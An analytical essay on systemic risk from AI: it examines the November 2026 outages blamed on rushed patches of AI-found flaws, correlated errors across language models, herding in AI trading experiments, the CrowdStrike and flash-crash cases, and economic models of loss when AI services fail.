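Most Exchange Online users lost access to their mailboxes, and the active disruption lasted nearly 24 hours. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that a software fix for the gateways contributed to the outage. Microsoft had begun installing the fix more than three months earlier.

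On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the United States. The halt lasted about five hours, according to *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026), and delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026). Officials told reporters they saw no sign of a cyberattack or of a connection with Microsoft's outage.

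The explanation for the air traffic failure became more specific over time. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy initially pointed to work by a contractor, L3Harris, which was updating old technology at a remote site. By 1 December, according to Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026), L3Harris had identified the trigger as incompatible routers, which flooded the FAA's network with messages. Replacing old copper lines with fibre is routine modernisation, and this explanation does not involve flaws found by AI.

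The other failures followed within days. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages, and some Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. The NSA lost its internal network for classified information. Apple's iCloud storage and Apple Pay also failed. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that none of the organisations called its failure an attack and that most blamed system upgrades that went wrong.

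### Rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found

The suspicion about AI was reasonable. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers can use similar models, so a company that learns of a flaw has an incentive to fix it immediately. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 security flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 a year later, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Stanciuc cites.

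A rise of that size can cause more outages even if the quality of the repairs stays the same. If one repair in 1,000 breaks something important and a company installs all of them, the chance of at least one such failure in a month is about 16% with 170 repairs and about 75% with 1,400. The quality probably falls too, because the same people have less time to test each repair. Few companies need every repair Microsoft issues, but most also run software from many other suppliers.

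Banks were under particular pressure. The European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to repair flaws faster because of AI (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, May 2026). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors for this work in the second quarter of the year (Tech Times UK, *Bank of America Hires 1,000 Extra Staff*, 2026), adding to 3,000 of its own staff (Forlini, *'A failure of implementation'*, 2026). The bank has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the repairs, according to an interview with its chief executive, Brian Moynihan (Colliander, *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter för att täppa till AI-hålen*, 2026).

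On 18 November the Washington Sun reported that bank executives and NSA officials had privately told members of Congress that such repairs caused the outages. Its three anonymous sources said that organisations had installed so many fixes so quickly that the fixes temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that badly implemented fixes had contributed to the NSA and bank outages. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches".

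The Trump administration said that the outages were unconnected. *Inside the secret briefings*, a Daily Mail story (Ibbetson, 2026), reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anything pointed to a link. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, saw no signs of a coordinated cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), was 98% certain that there had been no attack, but he also said that organisations had overwhelmed very old systems by putting new technology on top of them.

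Some of these statements are compatible with the Sun's story. The banks could have broken their own systems even if nobody attacked them. Even Rubio's denial fits if he meant that no failure set off another, because two banks under the same pressure could each rush their repairs in the same week without harming the other.

Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), a fact-check from the day the story appeared, rated the story's main claim misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given explanations that conflicted with it. It said the broader theory, that AI-driven repairs had caused the whole wave of outages, was unproven.

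The evidence about banks became stronger six days later, when Moynihan said publicly that real-time repairs in response to AI were causing the recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He was in a position to know about his own bank, but attributing the glitches to security improvements is also more flattering than most explanations.

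Rushed repairs probably caused at least some of the bank outages. The cause of the NSA's failure remains unsettled, because a senator's office and anonymous sources contradict the agency's account. For Apple, the case for a link rests mainly on timing. Microsoft's failure involved an older fix, and the air traffic halt had a separate cause. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sorts the causes in a similar way, but it also describes the whole period as the first real wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI.

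### Which conditions the November outages met

| Outage | Dependence on AI | Opacity | Slow correction | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Yes, to its customers |
| Air traffic | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Yes, nationwide |
| Banks | Not shown | Not shown | For some customers | Not shown between banks |
| Apple and NSA | Not shown | Not shown | Unclear | Unclear |

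AI found many of the flaws that engineers were rushing to fix. Nobody has shown that AI was running any of the services that failed. Email users, airlines and bank customers depended on software, but they would have depended on it just as much without AI. None of them was in the distributor's situation, where only an AI system can do the work.

There is also no good evidence that these failures were hard to understand. Microsoft published a preliminary explanation within days. The FAA restored flights within hours. The public learned about the incompatible routers more than two weeks later, but the engineers may have known much earlier.

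Slow correction is the best-supported condition. Airlines can't stockpile flights for when air traffic control is down, so a five-hour failure was already too long. A company can usually survive a day without email, but it may have an urgent order that can't wait. Bank customers can use the cash they have at home during an outage, and VandeHei and Allen advised readers to keep more of it in case their bank was down for a day or two.

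Unlike the distributor's case, the events also show that AI's speed can disrupt an organisation even if it has not handed any decisions over to AI. AI made finding flaws in software much faster than fixing them, because people still had to decide which repairs were urgent, test them and install them on old systems.

### Whether AI will also speed up correction

AI should be able to help with those later stages too. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by the programmer Boris Tane that AI agents should be the first to respond to outages. They would investigate each alarm, repair what they could and call a person only for the rest. Tane believes agents can already do most of this work. He has founded a company on that belief, so he has a stake in it, but the cases above give it some support.

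At Knight Capital, an AI agent that read every internal e-mail would have had 89 minutes before the market opened to connect 97 error messages with the previous week's new code. It could also have compared the code on all eight servers before anyone removed the correct copies. A current model would probably find both tasks easy, but a simpler program that raised an alarm, or a colleague with a checklist, could also have done them.

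At AWS, faster diagnosis would have achieved much less. Finding the cause instantly would have saved at most 50 minutes of the fourteen and a half hours. Even if an AI system at the distributor explained the milk fault, approved a repair and made it the moment the planner noticed the problem, the shops would still be short of fresh food for 18 hours. Recovery would start at hour 20 instead of hour 50, and deliveries would be normal at hour 66.

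To prevent the shortage, AI would also have to speed up detection or recovery. If it detected the fault at hour 2 and repaired it at once, deliveries would return to normal at hour 48, just as the stock ran out. If it detected the fault only at hour 20, but also repaired it at once and halved the recovery to 23 hours, deliveries would return to normal at hour 43. Better planning could shorten the recovery by finding new routes for the lorries and other suppliers for the food, but it could not make strawberries ripen sooner or let drivers go without rest. AI is likely to shorten correction most in services that consist mainly of software, such as payments, and least where people have to move goods or repair equipment.

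Hochstein objects that an agent responding to outages is itself a control system, and he regards AI agents as the most complex software people have ever built. Putting them in charge of repairs therefore adds new ways for a service to fail. For example, if the distributor's repair agent used the same model as its ordering agents, it might misread the warehouse's milk figures in the same way and report that everything was normal.

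The slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarise Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes hid each other's faults from the crew or counteracted the crew's attempts to recover. By compensating for a fault elsewhere, they could put the aircraft in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Systems meant to limit failures sometimes raised false alarms that led pilots to do the wrong thing. Faults could also speed up events, or appear when the crew was busy and had less time to diagnose them.

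AWS's health checks did something similar when they removed working equipment, and engineers had to switch off part of the protection to restore the service. But something went wrong in all 18 incidents, so they can show how automatic correction fails, but not how often it prevents an incident or whether it does more harm than good. The re-analysis also found that crews played a central part in resolving these problems by changing which automated systems were running. A firm that hands incident response to agents should therefore keep people who know how to do that.

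In the banks' case, AI could plausibly relieve the pressure it has created. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the repair will break. The person who approves the repair sees a recommendation but not the other systems the repair affects. This describes particular tools, and a better tool could test each repair on a copy of the bank's systems before recommending it. The copy would have to include the old programs that few employees remember, because those are most likely to break.

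### Whether the wave of repairs will pass

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks the outages are temporary. He told Forlini that he expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems in their software. He compares the work to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. On this view, some of the outages result from work that prevents worse ones. The officials and experts in VandeHei and Allen's account expect the disruption to last for months.

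The argument is sound for old software that nobody is changing, because such software contains a limited number of flaws. Repairs can introduce new flaws, but the work will still end if each repair creates fewer flaws, on average, than it removes. If one repair in ten introduces a new flaw, a company that starts with 10,000 flaws will need about 11,100 repairs.

The numbers could stay high for two reasons. Stronger models may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so each new generation could start another wave of discoveries. According to Tangermann, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organisation, expects attackers and defenders to keep competing for this reason. Companies are also adding new code faster, much of it written by AI agents, and that code will have flaws too. Models that find flaws before a program goes into use could offset this, but it is too early to tell which effect will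 be larger.

Outages may also continue after the number of repairs falls. The defect in Microsoft's gateway fix caused no visible trouble for more than three months, until maintenance, rerouted traffic and a busy day coincided. If some repairs that companies rushed out in the autumn of 2026 contain similar defects, a few of those defects will not show until well into 2027.

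## How one failure becomes many

The American banks that had outages in the same week of November 2026 may all have been rushing similar repairs. A bank that had cut every connection to its rivals would still have been exposed to that pressure, so it matters how failures multiply. There are three main routes:

- Common-cause failure: several systems fail together because they share a component, such as the same model or cloud provider.
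- Cascade: a failure passes from one system to the next because the second relies on the first.
- Harmful interaction: systems that each work as their designers intended do damage together.

Suppose five firms each process a fifth of a country's card payments. If all five use the same AI model to approve payments, an update that makes it reject good cards causes a common-cause failure.

If five firms process equal shares of payments and one firm's system breaks, the failure may spread as its customers switch to the other four. Split evenly, the switch gives each remaining firm a quarter more payments to process. All four overload if they can handle only 20% more than their usual volume, but if they can handle 30% more, they cope and the failure spreads no further.

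AI systems can fail through their interactions even when each one follows a sensible rule. Suppose five firms each use an AI agent to detect card fraud, and each agent treats a rise in refused cards at the other firms as a sign of an attack and tightens its own checks. One cautious firm could then lead all five to refuse almost every customer.

Definitions of systemic risk in finance do not always cover all three routes: cascade, common cause and interaction. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes one that requires "successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". This describes a cascade well but leaves out firms that fail at the same time for the same reason. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) concentrates on interaction and stresses that a system can behave badly even when every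 component behaves well. One event can also involve several routes. The October 2025 AWS outage was a cascade inside the company and a common-cause failure for its customers.

### Five payment firms and the beta factor

Suppose each of the five payment firms has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same month is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. That would happen about once every 830 million years.

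Now suppose that a tenth of each firm's failures come from a model that all five share. The shared model then fails in 0.1% of months, or about once every 83 years, and all five firms fail when it does. The chance of this happening at least once in the next ten years is about 11%.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor method. They split a component's failure probability *Q* into (1 − *β*)*Q*, the probability of a failure that affects only that component, and *βQ*, the probability of a failure that affects all similar components at once. Here *Q* is 1% and *β* is 10%.

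| Share of failures from the shared model (*β*) | All five firms fail together about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 830 million years |
| 1% | 830 years |
| 10% | 83 years |
| 50% | 17 years |
| 100% | 8 years |

Even a *β* of 1% makes the joint failure about a million times more frequent. Adding five more firms that use the same model would hardly reduce the risk of joint failure, since the shared part of the risk would stay the same.

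No firm could discover the danger from its own records, because each still fails in one month out of 100, whatever *β* is. The average number of failures across the five firms is also unchanged, but the failures happen together. A customer with accounts at two of the firms can normally use the second firm's card when the first fails, but not when the shared model fails.

The method is crude because it assumes that a shared fault always hits everyone. A bad update, for example, might affect only the firms that had installed it. The result also depends almost entirely on *β*, which nobody has measured for AI systems that run payments. There is, however, a good deal of evidence on the related question of how often different language models make the same mistakes.

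### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a harder set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

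Models from the same company made more similar errors than models from different companies, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In a hiring simulation, models ranked job applicants and each firm interviewed its top quarter. Even with 20 firms choosing models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants randomly. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the gap overstates the effect of shared mistakes.

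Testing models in pairs can also underestimate the chance that many will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these shared failures may reflect faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, an earlier study of 37 models, found questions that nearly all of them got "wrong" in the same way because the test was flawed.

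Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs, written by agents from several companies in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs; if the failures were independent, about 115 would be expected. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

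Using several programs still helped a lot. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two of the three share. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. The gain was even smaller if one model had written all five programs.

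The most serious objection to this research is that some questions are hard for any model. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about one question. If the same ten questions are too hard for either model, they will both be wrong on all ten, although neither has influenced the other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

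But the method Jo and colleagues used can also hide similarity. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation vanished too, even though one company had built them all. Without other models for comparison, the method treats any question that all of OpenAI's models fail as a hard question. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

If an unusual kind of payment is too hard for every available model, all five payment firms will mishandle it on the same day. Their customers will be affected in the same way as if the models had failed because they resemble one another. The cause matters more when a firm chooses a remedy, because buying a model with different training won't help if no model can do the task.

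### How concentrated the suppliers are

A few companies supply most of the models and most of the computers that run them. In autumn 2025, the market analysts Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received a little over 60% of spending on cloud infrastructure. That December, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what companies spent on access to language models. Both estimates are a year old, and the spending they measure includes many uses that a company could drop immediately.

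If the five payment firms buy their models from three suppliers, at least two firms must share a supplier. Firms with different models may still share a cloud provider, or a security program that runs on all their computers, without knowing it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that companies along the supply chain often don't share what they know about risks. They add that some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers work together, in which case no supplier knew about them beforehand.

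### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The update referred to a 21st input, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. Because Falcon loads early in startup, many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted.

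Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud risk for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its cost at $500 million.

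CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the affected computers could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to go to many of them, start them in safe mode and delete the file. According to CrowdStrike, about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the update.

The companies could operate without Falcon, the component they shared. An airline can fly without it for a day, and staff got the computers working by deleting part of it. A list of the systems a company needs in order to operate might therefore miss one whose failure would halt its operations. CrowdStrike's engineers found the fault quickly, and no AI was making the decisions. The case is strong evidence that a failure can spread through a shared component and be slow to correct, but not that such failures are hard to understand or that companies depend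 on AI.

A bad update to an AI model could reach its users even faster, because most firms use models that run on the supplier's computers. The supplier could also restore the old version for everybody at once, without anyone visiting 8.5 million machines. But restoring it would not undo what the agents had done in the meantime, such as sending money to the wrong accounts.

### The flash crash of May 2010

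The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of harmful interaction. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Tying sales to volume was meant to keep them from swamping the market, since a busy market can usually absorb more.

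High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. They try not to hold much for long, so they soon resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. These trades all counted as volume. A rule to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded. If traders passed the same contracts around until volume reached 50,000, the rule would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had arrived.

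The price of the contract fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and the fall spread to the shares themselves. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some for a penny a share. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

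*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017), a later study of the exchange's records, found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This supports the view that no program malfunctioned. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that he meant to cancel, but researchers disagree about how much these contributed to the crash.

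*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash differently, as algorithms with similar rules acting in unison. The high-frequency traders did resemble one another, but the official account depends just as much on a difference between them and the fund's program. The program treated volume as a sign that buyers were plentiful, while the traders produced volume without wanting to keep what they bought. Replacing half of the traders' programs with another company's would not necessarily have prevented this.

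A five-second pause was enough to begin the recovery, so the crash is not evidence of slow correction. It is also not evidence of dependence on AI, since the fund could have sold its contracts by hand over several days.

### Warnings about AI in financial markets

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann warned in 2024 that AI could make financial crises faster and more severe. AI that manages risk well may keep markets calm in a good year, but if many firms' systems work in similar ways, they may all start selling at the same moment. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned that firms using AI could take increasingly similar positions and react to stress in the same way, and that they relied on few suppliers. Two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, raised the same concern about small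 investors who follow AI advice, according to Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* (2025).

One part of this worry is herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, tested for it in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with financial professionals. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset that is normally worth 50 but may have changed to 0 or 100. If it has changed, each trader sees a private signal that is right 70% of the time, along with the price and the earlier trades.

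The professionals fully followed their own signal in 51% of decisions, while four language models did so in 97%. In another 12% of decisions, the professionals traded the same way regardless of their signal, either with the crowd or against it, which the models never did.

The models' reasoning makes this result less reassuring. In one round, Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided herding because it overlooked what earlier purchases implied about other traders' signals. Four of the previous six traders had bought and one had sold, and the price had reached 62. The model calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its own signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. With the information from earlier purchases included, the asset was worth 96 on a good signal and 83 on a bad one, so the profitable choice was to buy either way.

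When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise their profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions. This setup is closer to Danielsson's concern, since his slides, *AI and financial stability* (2025), treat AI as a rational maximising agent. He also says that other kinds of AI may matter more in finance than generative models. A trading firm will presumably want its system to maximise profit, and on this evidence AI is most likely to herd in that setting.

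### What a laboratory market can show

Researchers can isolate a cause in a laboratory market with tests that nobody could run on a real stock exchange. When Hansen and Lee changed one instruction and left everything else alone, herding rose from nothing to almost half of all decisions. When they swapped the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, the models traded against their own signal in 25% of cases.

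It is much less useful for showing how a real market will behave, partly because the researchers choose what each trader knows. Haoyang Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI trader, since nearly everything it reads is public. If ten traders each have an independent signal that is wrong 30% of the time, all ten will be wrong about six times in a million. If they all rely on the same news report, and it is wrong 30% of the time, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. They would then all sell at once, even if none of them were herding by copying the others' trades.

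In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same eight false reports, which all said that the official estimate of value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders. However, the reports also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured whether they would obey bad instructions. Real traders would also rarely see only false reports that all agreed.

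Other laboratory markets give conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most AI traders kept prices near the true value, and their results varied less than people's. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders repeated well-known human mistakes, such as expecting recent price rises to continue. Different models and instructions could explain the disagreement. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study, among those it reviewed, that had applied the standard measures of herding in real markets to live trading by AI agents. The experiments show that AI traders can herd and can also steady a market, but they don't show which is happening in real markets now.

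### Whether different suppliers would help

Requiring essential firms to use different suppliers is an obvious response to common-cause failure. Suppose three of the five payment firms use one model and two use another, and each model still fails in 0.1% of months. If the models fail independently, all five firms fail together about once in 77,000 years instead of once in 83 years. But with two models that can fail, an outage that takes out two or three firms at once happens about every 42 years. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the remaining firms can carry the extra payments without overloading.

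The benefit shrinks quickly if the models share faults. If a tenth of each model's serious failures also affect the other, all five firms fail together about once in 830 years. If half do, all five fail together about once in 170 years, only half as often as with a single supplier.

How much models share a failure probably depends on its type. A fire in a data centre or a bad update affects one supplier, and a firm with a second supplier can keep working. Models from different suppliers can share mistakes of judgement, because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading decisions and measured how similar their orders were, after removing the similarity that a sensible response to the price would explain. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, while more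 capable models were more alike. With only 21 pairs of models, the test could easily have missed a modest company effect, and Kim and colleagues found such an effect in much larger samples.

Ross and colleagues also give a formula for how far variety can help. If *N* models make errors with variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

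Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. In the paper's data, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would remove only about half of the variance.

Variety can also create harmful interactions. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, built a market in which six AI traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60. Each period's price is the traders' average forecast of the next period's price, plus 3, with the total divided by 1.05. If they all forecast 60, the price is 60, and if they all forecast 200, it is 193, so the price ends up close to a shared forecast even when that forecast is far from the asset's worth.

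When all six traders used Gemini 3 Flash, the price stayed at 60. In about half of the runs with six different models, it rose above 300 and stayed there for a while, although only two of those models produced such bubbles by themselves. In a market with five bubble-prone traders, Gemini first forecast 60, earned less than it could have, and switched to predicting what the others would do. Its earnings then rose above theirs, and the price swings became sharper. A rule requiring different models would have made the all-Gemini market less stable. But that market was stable because its traders happened to use a model that got the answer right, and a regulator could not count on firms to choose that model.

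Payment approvals and grocery orders do not depend on expectations the way stock trading does, so using different suppliers is more likely to help there than in a stock market. It would help most if at least one of the systems were not a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for an investment fund run by AI agents, warns that a shared model could turn 21 apparently different investment methods into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several companies and combining them with conventional programs that follow fixed rules.

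A conventional program can perform much worse than an AI agent on ordinary days and still be a useful backup, because it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. If the grocery distributor's agents misread the warehouse's milk figures, another company's agents might misread them too. A simple program that sent every shop what that shop had received in the last normal week would waste some food, but it would not use those figures.

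## How large the economic loss could be

Suppose the grocery distributor pays $5 million a year for its AI agents, or 0.25% of its sales. It could still lose $35 million in sales in its first week without them. The loss can far exceed the price because the price depends on how cheaply someone can supply the agents, while the loss depends on how much other work stops without them. For a whole economy, economists have a rule that estimates the damage using only sales figures, which works well for small shocks but badly for large ones.

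### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that when a small shock makes one industry less productive, total output falls in proportion to that industry's sales relative to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write the theorem as

d log *Y* / d log *A* = *λ*

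where *Y* is total output, *A* is the industry's productivity and *λ* is its sales divided by GDP. If *λ* is 4% and the industry becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by 0.04%. The industry now needs about 1% more resources to make the same goods, and its sales show how large that extra bill is. The theorem assumes an efficient economy. It leaves out who buys the industry's goods and whether they could manage without them, because for a small enough shock neither matters.

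The harm from a large shock depends on both a supplier's sales and how easily its customers can find a substitute. Walmart and American electricity production each have sales of about 4% of GDP, so by Hulten's rule the same shock to either would do the same harm. But if Walmart closed, shoppers could go elsewhere, while most businesses have no substitute for electricity. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) quotes the economist Larry Summers making this point in 2013. He imagined economists arguing that a country without 80% of its electricity could lose only about 3% of its output, when in fact "there wasn't really going to be much economy".

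Baqaee and Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to larger shocks by allowing for changes in an industry's share of sales. If buyers spend a larger share of their money on a product when it becomes scarce, they are finding it hard to replace. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, this correction raises the estimated loss of world output from 0.23% to 0.61%.

### Losing half of an economy's AI services

A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, shows how much the difficulty of replacement matters. Suppose AI services make up 3% of an economy's costs and a fraction *x* of them survives a failure, while all the workers, machines and materials remain available. Output, as a fraction of normal, is then

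*Y* = ((1 − *a*) + *a* × *x*^(−*r*))^(−1/*r*), with *r* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*

Here *a* is the cost share, 0.03, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is near zero, one input can hardly replace another. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *x*^*a*.

If half the AI services vanish and *σ* is 0.1, then *r* is 9 and *x*^(−*r*) is 512. Multiplying by 0.03 and adding 0.97 gives 16.33, and raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.73, so output falls by 27%.

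| Elasticity (*σ*) | Output lost if 1% of AI services vanish | If 10% vanish | If half vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 27% |

The elasticity hardly matters for a loss of 1%, so Hulten's rule is enough, but for a loss of half it determines whether the result is a mild recession or a collapse. A 27% fall in output lasting one week would reduce the year's output by about 0.5% (27% divided by 52). In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy, that is about $150 billion.

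Cheaper AI would not make the economy much safer. If falling prices cut AI's share of costs from 3% to 1%, the loss would still be 18% at an elasticity of 0.1, though it would shrink to 0.7% at an elasticity of 1.

The calculation has several weaknesses. The right elasticity for AI services is a guess, although Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that put the elasticity between other business inputs well below 1, and sometimes close to zero. A well-practised fallback would in effect raise the elasticity. The formula also treats the economy as one large firm that uses AI for everything. If only two fifths of the economy used AI, and spent 7.5% of its costs on it, that part's output would fall by 34% and total output by about 13%, provided the rest of the economy could carry on. And if all the AI vanished, the formula would give zero output for any elasticity below 1, whereas the distributor's 40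 planners could keep a tenth of its deliveries going.

### The first hours and the following months

Substitution is hardest in the first hours of a failure, when the distributor has no second system connected and its former planners have other jobs. Its contracts also fix the prices that might otherwise direct scarce food to the shops that need it most. After a month, it could have hired some people and simplified its routes. After six months, it may be using another company's agents.

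Studies of supply chains fit this pattern. Elliott and Jackson compare two of them. Firms' inputs behave as complements in quarterly data, meaning that a shortage of one makes the others less useful, but as weak substitutes over a year. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) similarly finds in theory that Hulten's theorem fails while firms cannot adjust their production and holds again in the long run.

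The total loss depends a good deal on how quickly the elasticity rises. Suppose half of all AI services are unavailable for 12 weeks. If the elasticity stayed at 0.1 throughout, the economy would lose about 6% of a year's output. If it were 0.1 for the first week, 0.2 for the next three and 0.5 for the remaining eight, the loss would be about 1.5%, with a third of it in the first week.

Stocks, by contrast, help most at the beginning, when they are fullest. The distributor's shops can sell normally for two days, even though nobody can replace the agents that quickly. The worst period therefore tends to come after the stocks run out and before substitutes arrive.

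Elliott and Jackson warn that even with a low elasticity, models like the one above miss part of the early damage because they assume that prices adjust and every worker stays busy. In a real shortage, a factory that lacks one cheap part may stop completely and leave its workers idle, so the table's figures could be too low.

### How supply networks pass losses on

Elliott and Jackson's main example is computer chips, a market of about $500 billion a year. If chip production becomes 5% less productive and the economy has time to adjust, the loss is about $25 billion, as Hulten's rule would suggest. In the short run, a 5% shortage of chips can cut production of all goods that contain chips by 5%. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion, ten times as much.

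The short-run figure is an upper limit. Buyers lose less if some of their suppliers still work, or if rival firms make the same product without the missing input. Losses also fall once prices adjust, because the remaining supply goes to the most valuable uses. But the loss reaches the limit when every producer in an industry relies on the same input and the disruption affects the whole supply of it. If AI agents handled the ordering for goods worth $6 trillion a year and half of the agents' capacity was lost, the limit would be about $58 billion a week, whatever firms paid for the agents.

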